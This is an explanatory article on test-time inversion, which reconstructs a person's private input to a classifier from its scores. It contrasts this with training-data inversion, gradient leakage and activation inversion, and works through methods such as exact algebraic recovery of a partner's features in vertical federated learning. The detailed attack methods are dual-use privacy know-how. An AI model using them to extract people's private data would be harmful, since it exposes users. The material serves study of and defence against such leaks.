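# Reconstructing a classifier's private inputs from its outputs: how test-time inversion works and how it differs from attacks on training data

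## What does the attacker see, and what is an attack function?

Test-time inversion is the reconstruction of a particular input to a trained machine-learning model from the model's output. Most of these models are classifiers, which assign an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes and usually output a short list of scores. Many services treat such scores as harmless. The owner keeps the photograph or medical record, and someone else receives only the result. Researchers study how much of the original input that recipient can work out.

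Online age checks are a current example. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026) found that in the most common kinds, users either identify themselves by name, email or phone number, or give the age-verification company an image of their face. Incode, an identity-verification company, sells an alternative that analyzes the face on the user's phone and uploads no image or video. Incode's servers receive only the results, such as whether the camera saw a live person, how good the capture was, and an estimated age, and use them to make the age decision. *Incode launches on-device age checks for platforms* (Salivio, 2026) reported that the chat platform Discord was testing the product.

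How much an observer sees depends on which part of the system it has access to. Incode says that its servers receive an estimated age and that the final output is a pass or fail against the platform's age threshold. Discord says that its video-selfie check also runs on the user's device and that the company receives only an age signal. An estimated age contains much less information than the lists of scores used in most of the research, and the experiments in that research attacked classifiers the researchers had trained themselves, not Incode's.

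Edge inference means running a model on a phone or another device at the user's end. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 papers, attributes its spread to privacy, security, speed and bandwidth, and to rules in fields like healthcare and finance that limit what data may leave the device. The device still runs a model that was trained elsewhere, possibly on a large server, and compressed to fit.

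Encrypted inference achieves much the same thing with cryptography. Techniques such as homomorphic encryption allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so a server can run the classifier on data it cannot read. In both settings the server has access to the output, which it needs to open the account or approve the payment, but not to the input or the model's intermediate calculations. Malekzadeh and Gündüz argue in *Vicious Classifiers* that this arrangement does not guarantee users meaningful privacy. Stronger cryptography would not change that, because the server must still receive the output, and the output must depend on the private input for the classifier to be useful.

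### From logits to a label

Write the classifier as a function F. Its input x is a list of d numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, or a person's age and income. From these the classifier computes one raw score for each of k classes. The raw scores are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. Most classifiers convert them into probabilities with the softmax function. If the logits are z₁, z₂, …, zₖ, the probability of class i is

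pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)].

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The resulting list of probabilities is the confidence vector.

Softmax discards a little information. Adding the same constant a to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(a), which cancels between the numerator and denominator and leaves the probabilities unchanged. An attacker who has the confidence vector can still recover the differences between logits, because ln pᵢ − ln pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ, but not the logits themselves.

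Classifiers that give separate yes-or-no answers (such as whether a face is smiling), by contrast, usually pass each logit z through the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Malekzadeh and Gündüz note that this function is one-to-one. Anyone who sees p can compute z = ln(p / (1 − p)), so releasing the probability reveals as much as releasing the logit.

Services often release less than the full confidence vector. In *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, Yang, Chang and Liang (2019) give the example of ImageNet, an image collection with over 20,000 classes. Most scores on such a task are tiny, so it is more practical to release only the top five or ten. They define a truncated output as a confidence vector that keeps its m largest values and sets the rest to zero. The least a classifier can usefully release is a label, which is the name of the top class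 without its score. The table shows the output for one input in all four forms, using the five-class example from Yang and colleagues and a set of logits that would produce it.

| Form of output | What the observer receives |
| --- | --- |
| Logits | (2.49, 0.00, 0.19, 1.39, 0.59) |
| Confidence vector | (0.60, 0.05, 0.06, 0.20, 0.09) |
| Truncated output, m = 2 | (0.60, 0, 0, 0.20, 0) |
| Label | class 1 |

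Logits of (12.49, 10.00, 10.19, 11.39, 10.59) would give the same confidence vector. An observer can compute any row of the table from a row above it but not from a row below, so an attacker who receives logits can do at least as well as one who receives any other row. The truncated output replaces three scores with zeros, but an attacker can still work out their sum. The two released scores add up to 0.80, so the three hidden ones add up to 0.20.

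A server's request for logits, the raw class scores, is not evidence of bad intent. The label is enough if the server needs only the top class, but Malekzadeh and Gündüz list ordinary reasons for requesting the logits: to rank the top few classes, to measure how uncertain the prediction is, and to catch inputs that are malicious or unlike anything in the training data.

### The attack function

Call the person whose private input went through the classifier the victim. The attacker sees the victim's output, F(x), in whichever of the four forms the service releases, and wants x. An attack function A is a rule that takes an observed output and returns an estimate of the input:

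x̂ = A(F(x)).

The process is x → F(x) → x̂. The classifier computes F(x) from the victim's data x, and the attacker uses F(x) to compute x̂, a reconstruction of x.

Terms for this attack vary. Yang and colleagues call it "data reconstruction". RAND's *Input Extraction*, a short guide to the threat, uses "input extraction" and "model inversion" interchangeably and distinguishes them from data extraction. Many other authors reserve "model inversion" for attacks that recover a model's training data, which is a different threat.

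The definition doesn't specify how A works. A could be a formula, a second neural network trained to reconstruct inputs, or a search that adjusts a candidate input until the classifier's output on it matches the observed output. If two victims' inputs gave identical outputs, none of these methods can use the outputs to tell the inputs apart.

### What the attacker knows beforehand

Papers in this field often describe an attacker who works from outputs alone, meaning that the attacker observes nothing else about the victim. The attacker may already know a great deal before the victim's output arrives.

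Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, make the separation visible in their notation. They write the attack as

x̂_target = A(x_adv, v, θ),

where v is the confidence vector the attacker observes, θ stands for the classifier's internal parameters (its weights), and x_adv is a part of the input that the attacker already holds. Only v is news. In the shorter form A(F(x)), all the earlier knowledge has gone into the making of A.

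Access to the classifier is the most important part of that knowledge. Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues (2021) use the standard terms in *Survey*, a review of how deployed models leak data. With black-box or query access, an attacker can choose inputs and see the outputs. White-box access adds the model's architecture and parameters, and gray-box access covers everything in between. In *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker who knows everything about the function that processes the input except any random noise added to it. They follow an old rule of security engineering that protection should not depend on keeping the design secret. The assumption suits edge inference well because the model sits on devices that the provider does not control. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite numerous studies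 in which researchers bypassed the software and hardware meant to isolate such models.

The attacker may also hold auxiliary data, meaning examples that resemble the victim's input but come from elsewhere. For an attack on a face classifier, public photographs of strangers are enough. Yang and colleagues trained a face classifier on pictures of 530 people, then prepared an auxiliary set of 195,727 images of 9,881 celebrities, excluding anyone who appeared in the classifier's own data. An attacker with query access can run the classifier on each auxiliary image and store the image with its output. These pairs are examples of the relation the attacker wants to reverse, and collecting them doesn't require observing the victim.

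### Another user, the provider and the partner

The literature describes three kinds of attacker, who differ much more in what they know beforehand than in what they see.

The attacker who knows the least is another user of the same service, whom Yang and colleagues call a curious user. This attacker can query the classifier and has auxiliary data, but doesn't know the classifier's architecture, parameters or training data. Victims might share their outputs themselves, as Yang and colleagues note of websites that score the beauty of a face, whose users post their scores on social media for fun. The curious user doesn't need to know the number of classes in advance, and can estimate it by running enough images through the classifier and counting the distinct classes it returns.

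The provider built the classifier, so it has the parameters and training data and can prepare the attack function before anyone uses the classifier. In the setting of Malekzadeh and Gündüz, the server owns the classifier and the user runs it, either on their own device or under encryption. The user can inspect the whole model, including its weights, but this gives limited protection because the user cannot tell from the weights what objective the provider trained them for. A provider can train the classifier so that its scores carry extra information about the input. Even without doing so, the provider is well placed to reconstruct inputs because it has white-box access and data similar to the users' own.

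Unlike the other attackers, the partner already holds some of the victim's data. Luo and colleagues study vertical federated learning, in which several organisations hold different facts about the same people and train a joint model without sharing those facts. In their example, a bank that decides on credit-card applications knows each applicant's age and income, while a financial-technology company knows the applicant's deposits and how often the applicant shops online. To judge a new applicant, the bank sends the company an identifier, both sides feed their figures into a secure protocol, and the bank receives only the confidence vector. The bank also has the model's parameters, because it needs them to interpret the decisions. As the attacker, the bank wants to learn the company's two figures.

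The bank follows the protocol exactly but tries to infer more from the result than the company meant to share. With more than two organisations, several may pool what they hold against the rest. Luo and colleagues call their setting the most stringent one because the attacker has no statistics about how the missing values are distributed. But the bank still has more to work with than the curious user does. It knows the parameters and half of the input, and probably also the names, types and value ranges of the features it is missing.

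### The best guess under squared error

Some attack functions are better than others, and a loss function puts a number on the difference. It measures how far an estimate x̂ lies from the true input x. The attacker looks for the A that makes the average loss as small as possible:

minimise E[loss(A(F(x)), x)],

where E stands for the average over all the inputs that victims might submit, each weighted by how likely it is. The attacker does not have the victims' inputs, so in practice the average runs over auxiliary data, and Yang and colleagues truncate the outputs on those data in the same way as the victim's.

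The average is essential because, as Maeng and colleagues point out, for any single fixed input there is an attack that reconstructs it perfectly without seeing any output, by always returning that input. This attack does badly as soon as the inputs vary.

The most common loss is mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the input's estimated and true values. In a greyscale photograph with pixel values from 0 to 1, an estimate that is off by 0.1 at every pixel has a mean squared error of 0.01.

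Under this loss the best attack function has a simple description: for each output, return the average of all the inputs that could have produced it, weighted by their probability. To see why, fix an output y and let μ be that weighted average. Suppose the attacker answers c whenever y appears. Over the inputs that produce y,

average of ‖x − c‖² = average of ‖x − μ‖² + ‖μ − c‖²,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary distance. (The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average cancel out.) The attacker has no control over the first term on the right, which measures how widely the possible inputs scatter. The second term is smallest, at zero, when c equals μ.

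Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, call this average the expected pre-image, and it explains why reconstructions often look blurred. If an output is compatible with a face turned slightly left and one turned slightly right, the best reconstruction under squared error is the two images overlaid, which is blurred where the output doesn't determine the input.

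The average also depends strongly on what the attacker knew in advance. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained networks to rebuild colour photographs from HOG descriptors, which summarise the edge directions in an image. They computed the descriptors from greyscale copies, so the descriptors held no colour information. The networks still often gave sky, sea, grass and trees the right colours, because they could use the shapes in the picture and the usual colours of such things in the training photographs. In other pictures, including some of people, areas stayed grey, as one would expect from an average over many plausible colours. A correct detail in a reconstruction may therefore come mostly from general knowledge of the world rather than from the victim's output.

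For example, suppose the private input is equally likely to be 0, 0.4 or 1, and the classifier gives 0 and 0.4 the same score but gives 1 a different one. An attacker who sees the score for 1 knows the input is 1. An attacker who sees the shared score knows only that the input is 0 or 0.4, and the guess that minimizes the average squared error is their average, 0.2. The squared errors for inputs 0, 0.4 and 1 are then 0.04, 0.04 and 0, for an average of about 0.027.

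By comparison, an attacker who ignored the score would do best by always guessing the mean of the three inputs, 0.467. The average squared error would then be 0.169, so seeing the score removes most of the error. This 0.169 is the variance of the inputs, which Maeng and colleagues give as the general error of always guessing the mean.

| How the attacker answers | Input 0 | Input 0.4 | Input 1 | Average squared error |
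| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the overall mean | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.169 |
| The average of the inputs that fit the score | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.027 |
| The same, wrongly believing 0.4 three times as likely as 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.033 |
| One of the inputs that fit the score, here 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.053 |

The third row of figures shows the effect of poor auxiliary data. The attacker's method is sound, but the examples it relies on don't reflect how common each input is, so the answer shifts from 0.2 to 0.3, a small error in this case.

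The last row shows that which attack is better depends on how success is measured. By squared error, answering 0 is twice as bad as answering 0.2, but it gets the input exactly right two times out of three. The attack that answers 0.2 does so only one time in three, and 0.2 is not even a value the input can take. Yang and colleagues have the same conflict between measures. They state the attacker's goal as finding the most probable input that fits the observed output, but they train their networks with a squared-distance loss, whose best answer is the average of the inputs that fit. The two goals nearly coincide when those inputs all look much alike, but otherwise the average can be a picture that matches no real person.

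## How does this differ from attacks on training data, gradients and activations?

Several other attacks on machine-learning models also produce a reconstructed photograph or a guess about a person, and authors often give them the same names. They differ most clearly in what the attack function takes in and returns.

| Attack | What the attack function receives | What it returns | Whose data is at risk |
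| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test-time inversion | The output for one victim's input | An estimate of that input | Someone who uses the finished model |
| Training-data inversion, by class | The trained model and a class label | A typical member of the class | People in the training set |
| Training-data inversion, by record | The trained model, sometimes with other training records | A particular training example | Someone in the training set |
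| Gradient leakage | A training update | The examples behind the update | Someone who contributes to training |
| Activation inversion | The values at an internal layer for one input | An estimate of that input | Someone who uses the finished model |
| Property inference | The trained model | A fact about the whole training set | The training set as a group |
| Membership inference | The trained model and a known record | Yes or no | Someone who may be in the training set |

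In test-time inversion, the attacker treats the model as background knowledge, and the victim's output is the only new information about the private input. In training-data inversion, the attacker has no such output and instead uses the model itself as evidence, because its weights depend on the training examples.

Property inference and membership inference reveal much less than a reconstruction does. Property inference describes the training set as a whole and usually exposes no particular person. *Inference Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attacker who works out whether a set of training faces has twice as many men as women or equal numbers of each. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and learns only whether it was in the training set. The attack in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) trains a second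 model to distinguish a classifier's predictions on its training inputs from its predictions on other inputs. Membership alone can be harmful to reveal. If the training set came from a clinic, for example, it may show that a person had tests or treatment for a particular disease.

### Searching for a face that fits a name

In the best-known attack on training data, the attacker has a face classifier and a person's name, and wants a picture of that person. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) describe this attack in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. They trained face classifiers on 40 people, with each person's name as a class. The attacker does not observe the classifier's output for any private photograph.

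The attack is a search. It begins with an image in which every pixel is zero and defines a cost,

c(x) = 1 − p_name(x),

where p_name(x) is the classifier's probability that image x shows the named person. The attacker computes how the cost would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats. The search runs for at most 5,000 steps, stops early if 100 steps bring no improvement, and returns the best image it found.

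The researchers tested the reconstructions by hiring online workers to match each one to one of five photographs or say that the person was not among them. With the simplest classifier, the workers were right 75% of the time overall, and when the target was among the photographs, they identified the target up to 87% of the time. Random guessing would have scored just under 20%. The search took 1.4 seconds on average. Two larger networks made fewer classification errors (4.2% and 3.3%, against 7.5% for the simplest classifier), but their reconstructions were fainter and blurrier.

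This kind of search tends to fail on deep networks. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey *Model Inversion Attacks* that it produces images that score very highly for the class but are unrecognizable. Later attackers therefore searched only among images that a generative model can produce. They trained that model on public photographs, so every candidate at least looks like a face.

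A search for a typical member of class 1 pushes the first score as close to 1 as possible. A test-time attacker looks for an input whose scores match all five numbers in the output from the previous section, (0.60, 0.05, 0.06, 0.20, 0.09). The 0.20 for class 4 helps that attacker because it reflects something about the photograph that produced the output that most members of class 1 may not share.

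### Recovering a training example from the weights

Other attacks on training data target one particular record. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) gave their attacker the model's weights, the training algorithm and every training record except one. They call this attacker unrealistic, but chose it because a defence that stops it will also stop weaker attackers.

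For simple models the missing record follows from algebra. Suppose a "model" is nothing more than the average of four salaries, and the average is 50. An attacker who knows that three of them are 40, 45 and 55 can subtract their sum from 200 and get 60. Linear and logistic regression work in a similar way. Training ends at the weights θ where the gradients of the loss, summed over all the records, cancel out. The gradient for the unknown record z must therefore balance the rest:

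∇c(z, θ) = − (sum of ∇c(z′, θ) over the known records z′),

where c is the loss on one record. The attacker can compute the right-hand side. If the model has an intercept term, the equation has an exact solution for z, and it makes no difference whether the model overfits its training data.

This shortcut does not work for neural networks, so the attacker learns the relation from examples. To make each example, the attacker adds a spare image to the known records, trains a complete model on the result, and stores the model's weights with the image. After thousands of repetitions, the attacker trains a second network to map weights back to images and applies it to the real model's weights.

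Balle and colleagues tried this on 1,000 targets each from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The average mean squared error was 0.0089 on MNIST and 0.0049 on CIFAR-10. The closest image the attacker already held had average errors of 0.0232 and 0.0291, so the reconstructions must have drawn on information about the missing image in the trained weights. When the attacker did not know the random weights from which training began, the errors rose to 0.0695 and 0.0931, worse than those of the closest known image.

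This attack has the same structure as test-time inversion, with the training algorithm in place of the classifier. The algorithm turns the private record into weights, and the attacker learns to reverse that process. The attack also worked, less accurately, when the attacker could see only the model's logits (errors of 0.0110 and 0.0198). An attack that uses outputs is therefore not necessarily test-time inversion. In this case, the attacker used the model's responses to their own queries to reconstruct a record from the training set.

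### Training updates

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant uses their own examples to compute how the model's parameters should change, and sends only that update, called a gradient, to a central server. A gradient leakage attack reconstructs those examples from the gradient.

The usual method is gradient matching. The server knows the parameters θ and receives g, the gradient of the loss L for the participant's private example x with label y. It invents a candidate x′ with a label y′, computes the gradient that this candidate would have produced, and adjusts the candidate to shrink

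‖∇L(F(x′), y′) − g‖².

If the two gradients agree, x′ may be close to x. As with face searches, attackers often add a generative model to keep the candidates realistic.

An attacker who has the gradients for a single unit of a network can calculate that unit's inputs exactly. The unit multiplies each input value xⱼ by a weight wⱼ, adds the products together and adds a constant b. Let δ be how fast the loss changes with the unit's result. By the chain rule, the gradient for b is δ and the gradient for wⱼ is δxⱼ, so dividing the second by the first gives xⱼ. If the gradient is −0.4 for the constant and −0.08, −0.20 and −0.36 for three weights, the inputs were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. When an update averages over many examples, the same division gives a blend of them, which is harder to separate into individual examples.

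Gradients are also large. One CIFAR-10 classifier that Balle and colleagues attacked had about 55,000 parameters, so its gradient would contain about 55,000 numbers, compared with 3,072 pixel values in each image and ten scores in the classifier's output. A result for gradient leakage is therefore poor evidence about what an attacker could do with ten scores. Balle and colleagues also consider gradient leakage easier than their own attack, because each update involves only a small batch of examples, whereas they had to reverse the whole training process.

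### Activations

Activation inversion is the attack most similar to test-time inversion. It also targets one input to a trained model, but the attacker sees the model's intermediate values, called activations. The usual setting is split inference, in which a phone runs the early layers of a model on a photograph and sends the activations, but not the photograph itself, to a server that runs the remaining layers.

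*DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) shows how much these values can reveal to a server that knows the phone's part of the model completely, which is realistic when the phone uses a public model. The attack uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the attacker runs the generator's current estimate of the clean picture through the phone's layers, compares the resulting activations with those the phone sent, and steers the next step to reduce the difference.

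The researchers attacked several image encoders, including the widely used CLIP-ViT-B/16, whose activations they intercepted at different depths. They scored the reconstructed images with LPIPS, which measures how different two images look and tracks human judgement better than squared error does. Lower scores mean a closer match.

| Where the attacker intercepts CLIP-ViT-B/16 | Best earlier attack (LPIPS) | DRAG (LPIPS) |
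| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 0 | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| Layer 3 | 0.021 | 0.037 |
| Layer 6 | 0.078 | 0.047 |
| Layer 9 | 0.214 | 0.097 |
| Layer 12 | 0.579 | 0.186 |

At the early layers, an older search method did better than DRAG, though both were very accurate. The older methods had failed by layer 12, the last layer, while DRAG still produced recognisable pictures. The test used only ten images from each of three collections.

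Some of the detail in the layer-12 pictures probably came from the generator. When Lei and colleagues replaced the generator with one trained only on pictures of bedrooms, the LPIPS score at layer 12 worsened from 0.186 to 0.494. The activations were the same in both cases, but the attacker's prior knowledge of what images look like had changed.

Even at layer 12, the attacker has about 150,000 numbers to work from, roughly as many as the image itself contains. The encoder cuts a 224-by-224 colour image into 196 patches and represents each with 768 numbers. A classifier built on it would reduce these to one score per class, which is 1,000 scores for the standard ImageNet task. DRAG therefore doesn't show that anyone could rebuild a photograph from those scores.

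### Memorisation, strangers and private training

Attacks on training data work only if the trained model carries some trace of the people in the training set. They are often much weaker against everyone else. In a second experiment from 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues attacked decision trees built from survey answers, trying to infer whether respondents had cheated on a spouse or watched pornographic films. Their best attack produced no false positives for people known to be in the training data, but it was significantly less precise for people outside it.

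Test-time inversion does not require the input to have left a trace in the model during training. It works because the output depends on the input, which is true for any input, including a photograph of someone who was not in the training data. The model being inverted need not even be trained. Dosovitskiy and Brox, for example, inverted HOG descriptors, which are computed by a fixed formula. Deleting a person's records from a training set, or never collecting them, therefore does not protect that person from inversion when they later use the model.

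A test-time attack also has a single right answer, the particular photograph the victim submitted, so a researcher who has that photograph can measure how far the reconstruction is from it. The same is true of the attack by Balle and colleagues, because exactly one record is missing. A search for a typical class member has no single right answer, since many different pictures of a person are equally good, so the 2015 face study needed human judges.

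The difference also matters for differential privacy, the standard mathematical guarantee for training data. A randomised training algorithm K is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S].

With ε = 1, changing one person's record can make any result of training at most 2.72 times as likely. Someone who studies the finished model can therefore learn little about whether that person's record was used. Balle and colleagues found that values of ε too large to rule out membership inference still prevented their reconstructions.

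In test-time inversion, the victim's input is not in D₁ or D₂. It reaches the classifier after training, when the random noise that protects the training records is already fixed in the weights, and the classifier computes F(x) with no further randomness. If two inputs give different scores, an attacker who sees the scores can therefore tell them apart with certainty, however small ε was during training. Private training may still change how much the outputs reveal, because it produces a different and usually less accurate classifier, but its guarantee doesn't cover the queried input. A guarantee for that input would require a defence that acts on the input or the output.

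### Was the warfarin attack a privacy breach?

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the term "model inversion", is hard to place in the table. It concerned warfarin, a drug that reduces blood clotting. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and too much or too little can be fatal. The dose depends partly on two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, so medical researchers have published formulas that predict it from a patient's genes, age, height and other facts. The study examined whether someone could use such a formula in reverse to find out a patient's genes.

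The attacker has the formula, published summary statistics, some background facts about the patient, and the patient's stable dose, which is the dose doctors settled on through repeated blood tests, not the formula's prediction. For each possible variant of the gene, the attacker computes the dose the formula would predict, then multiplies how common the variant is by how well that prediction agrees with the real dose. The attacker guesses the variant with the largest result.

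As an invented example, suppose the formula predicts a weekly dose of 20 milligrams for a patient with variant A, 30 for variant B and 42 for variant C. Suppose also that the patient's real dose is 28 milligrams and the formula's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8.

| Variant | Share of patients | Predicted dose | Fit to the real dose | Share × fit | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
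| A | 0.28 | 20 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 28% |
| B | 0.36 | 30 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 58% |
| C | 0.36 | 42 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 13% |

Before learning the dose, the attacker could do no better than a 36% guess. Afterwards, variant B is the clear favourite at 58%.

The real results for VKORC1 were similar. Always guessing the most common variant was right 36% of the time, and the attack improved on that by up to 22 percentage points. It came within about five points of a model trained directly to predict the gene. For CYP2C9, where guessing the most common variant was already right 75% of the time, the attack did not improve accuracy.

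Fredrikson and colleagues treat this as a breach of genetic privacy. The opposing view is that drawing conclusions about a person from a general pattern is what science is for. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021), written by ten specialists in differential privacy and cryptography during a dispute over US census data, illustrates this view with an example about smoking. Because medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, anyone who hears that a 40-year-old Mr. S smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk. The studies did not violate his privacy, and he may not even have been born when they appeared. The paper is not about warfarin, but its argument applies there too. The link between VKORC1 and the dose is a fact of human biology, so the formula would expose a patient who had refused to take part in the research almost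 as much as one who had agreed.

The study's figures largely support this reading. The attack on VKORC1 was only three points more accurate for the 2,644 patients in the training data than for the 853 outside it, so most of the gain of up to 22 points came from biology and only a little from taking part in the study. That small contribution was real, though, because the attack was still more accurate on average for training patients when the researchers split the data in 100 other ways.

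Fredrikson and colleagues also trained differentially private versions of the formula. With ε at 1 or below, the gap between participants and outsiders disappeared, and the attack on VKORC1 did only about five points better than guessing. But in simulated clinical trials with ε at 5 or below, the risk of death and other serious harm rose to as much as 1.26 times the risk under current practice. The noise hid the link between gene and dose from both attackers and doctors. This is what one would expect if most of the leak was the medical finding itself.

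None of this excuses test-time inversion, because the argument about Mr. S defends publishing a general pattern, not revealing that Mr. S smokes. The corresponding personal fact is the patient's dose in the warfarin case and the classifier's output in test-time inversion. The output is much more closely tied to the private data, because the classifier calculated it from the victim's own input. The 2014 paper includes a simpler version of the attack that assumes the formula is always right and keeps only the candidates whose predicted dose equals the known one. If the attacker had the formula's own prediction for a patient, this would be test-time inversion of one missing feature, much like the bank's attack in the study by Luo and colleagues.

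Some of what a test-time attacker reconstructs is still ordinary inference, such as the blue skies in Dosovitskiy and Brox's reconstructions. By the reasoning of Bun and colleagues, a correct guess of that kind is not a leak, just as the conclusion about Mr. S's cancer risk is not. The output leaks only what the attacker could not have guessed without it.

### When the attacker sees only a label

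Test-time inversion and training-data inversion become more similar as the service releases less output. Two photographs of the same person usually produce different confidence vectors, and the attacker can use the difference if the service releases the full vector. If it releases only the top class, the attacker can't distinguish between inputs in that class. The reconstruction that minimizes expected squared error is then the average of all the inputs the classifier would put in that class. An attack on a 40-person face classifier that releases only the top name can therefore return at most 40 different pictures, one per name, however many victims it is used on.

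Such a picture is close to what the 2015 face search is meant to produce, a general likeness of the named person. Zhou and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey, calling the result of the 2015 search a "class-representative image" and the result of Yang and colleagues' inversion network, which worked from confidence vectors, an "input-like image".

The harm from this likeness depends on who the victim is. If the victim is one of the 40 people, the attacker gets a fair idea of their face but not the pose, expression or background. If the victim is not one of the 40, the label is the name of whichever of them the classifier scores as most similar, so the reconstruction shows the wrong person. If the classes are broad, such as dogs and cats, the reconstruction from a photo of a dog is a blurred average of dogs.

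A label can still reveal damaging information even if nobody reconstructs the input. Anyone with the model can produce a typical image for the class "malignant tumour", but only someone who sees the output for a patient's scan learns that the classifier put it in that class. A provider can also train a classifier so that its output reveals one chosen attribute of the input, such as the person's race, but not the rest.

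### Two meanings of "model inversion"

Most recent surveys use "model inversion" for attacks on training data. Zhou and colleagues define it as recovering either training data or sensitive characteristics that the model represents. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar definition, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups model inversion with membership inference and training data extraction. RAND's guide, by contrast, uses the term for attacks on what users submit to a deployed model.

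Either use could be called the original meaning of "model inversion". The 2014 warfarin study used the term for predicting a sensitive attribute that is an input to a model, which is close to RAND's sense. But the patients it targeted were in the training data, and the 2015 study recovered the faces of people in a training set. Later researchers mostly followed the 2015 study's usage.

Wu and colleagues, who set out to clarify the terminology, would call the genotype attack "attribute inference" and reserve "model inversion" for attacks on training data. They found that some papers treat membership inference as a kind of model inversion, some use "model inversion" and "attribute inference" interchangeably, and others say "reconstruction attack" instead. They also describe the "feature inference" of Luo and colleagues as model inversion under another name, although the bank in that study wanted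 a new applicant's data rather than training data.

The surveys do not keep strictly to their own definitions either. Zhou and colleagues include attacks on activations in split inference and Yang and colleagues' network, which reconstructs the input behind a particular output. Fang and colleagues define the attack by its threat to training data, but note that with text the target is sometimes a user's input or the prompt that precedes it. RAND's guide mixes the categories in the other direction by listing the harm of membership inference, exposure of a person's participation in a dataset, among the consequences of input extraction.

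## When can the input be calculated exactly from the output?

An attacker can sometimes calculate the private input exactly, using only simple algebra and no training. In the clearest case, from the study by Luo and colleagues, a bank has the classifier's parameters, the confidence vector, and a credit-card applicant's age and income. It wants the applicant's deposit and online-shopping figures, which only its partner company holds. Real firms have similar arrangements. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of WeBank, a Chinese bank that works with an invoice agency to build financial risk models for its business customers.

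### Counting equations

The exact attack works on logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. For each class, logistic regression multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Because each logit is a plain weighted sum, the bank can split it into a part it can compute and a part it can't:

zᵢ = aᵢ + wᵢ · x.

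Here x contains only the company's features, and wᵢ contains their weights for class i. The product wᵢ · x is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The term aᵢ covers everything the bank can calculate on its own from the applicant's age and income.

The bank doesn't see the logits, but the confidence vector gives it the differences between them, since ln(pᵢ / pₖ) = zᵢ − zₖ. Subtracting the equation for the last class, k, from the equation for class i gives

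(wᵢ − wₖ) · x = ln(pᵢ / pₖ) − (aᵢ − aₖ).

The bank knows every number in this equation except x. Each class except the last gives one such equation, so k classes give k − 1 linear equations. Comparing other pairs of classes adds no information, because those equations follow from these. If the company holds k − 1 features or fewer, the bank can usually solve for all of them. With two classes, such as approve and reject, there is one equation, so the bank can solve for one feature.

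For example, suppose a classifier has three classes and two unknown features, with logits (x₁, x₂, 0). If the true input is (2, 1), the exponentials of the logits are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the confidence vector is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). The attacker recovers the input by computing ln(0.665 / 0.090) = 2.00 and ln(0.245 / 0.090) = 1.00.

The calculation depends on precise scores. If the service rounds them to one decimal place, the attacker sees (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and gets ln 7 = 1.95 and ln 2 = 0.69. The first answer is still close because rounding raised both the first and third scores, so the two errors partly cancel. The second is far off because rounding lowered the second score and raised the third. A small score can also round to zero, which has no logarithm, so the attacker can't use that equation.

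The equations must also be independent, meaning that none follows from the others. If the logits were (x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ + 2x₂, 0), both equations would show only that the two features add up to 3. Rassouli, Varasteh and Gündüz (2022), in *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, state the condition using the rank of the matrix of weight differences, which is the number of independent equations. They note that in many practical cases the rank is as high as the numbers of classes and features allow.

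Luo and colleagues work through an example with the bank. The applicant is 25, has an income of 2,000, and receives scores of (0.867, 0.084, 0.049) across three classes. After the bank subtracts its own part, it has two equations:

0.0003 × deposit + 0.01 × shopping = 2.434

−0.0002 × deposit + 0.03 × shopping = −1.511

The solution is a deposit of 8,011.8 and a shopping figure of 3.046. The true values are 8,000 and 3, and the small errors come from rounding the scores to three decimals. With two decimals, the calculation gives a deposit of about 8,218, which is off by 3%, and a shopping figure of about 2.1, which is off by 29%. The same rounding can therefore hide one feature much better than another.

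### Tests on four datasets

Luo and colleagues tested the attack on four public datasets. They scaled every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and treated between 10% and 60% of the features as unknown to the attacker.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Classes | Most unknown features the attacker can solve for exactly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Credit card | 30,000 | 23 | 2 | 1 |
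| News popularity | 39,797 | 59 | 5 | 4 |
| Drive diagnosis | 58,509 | 48 | 11 | 10 |

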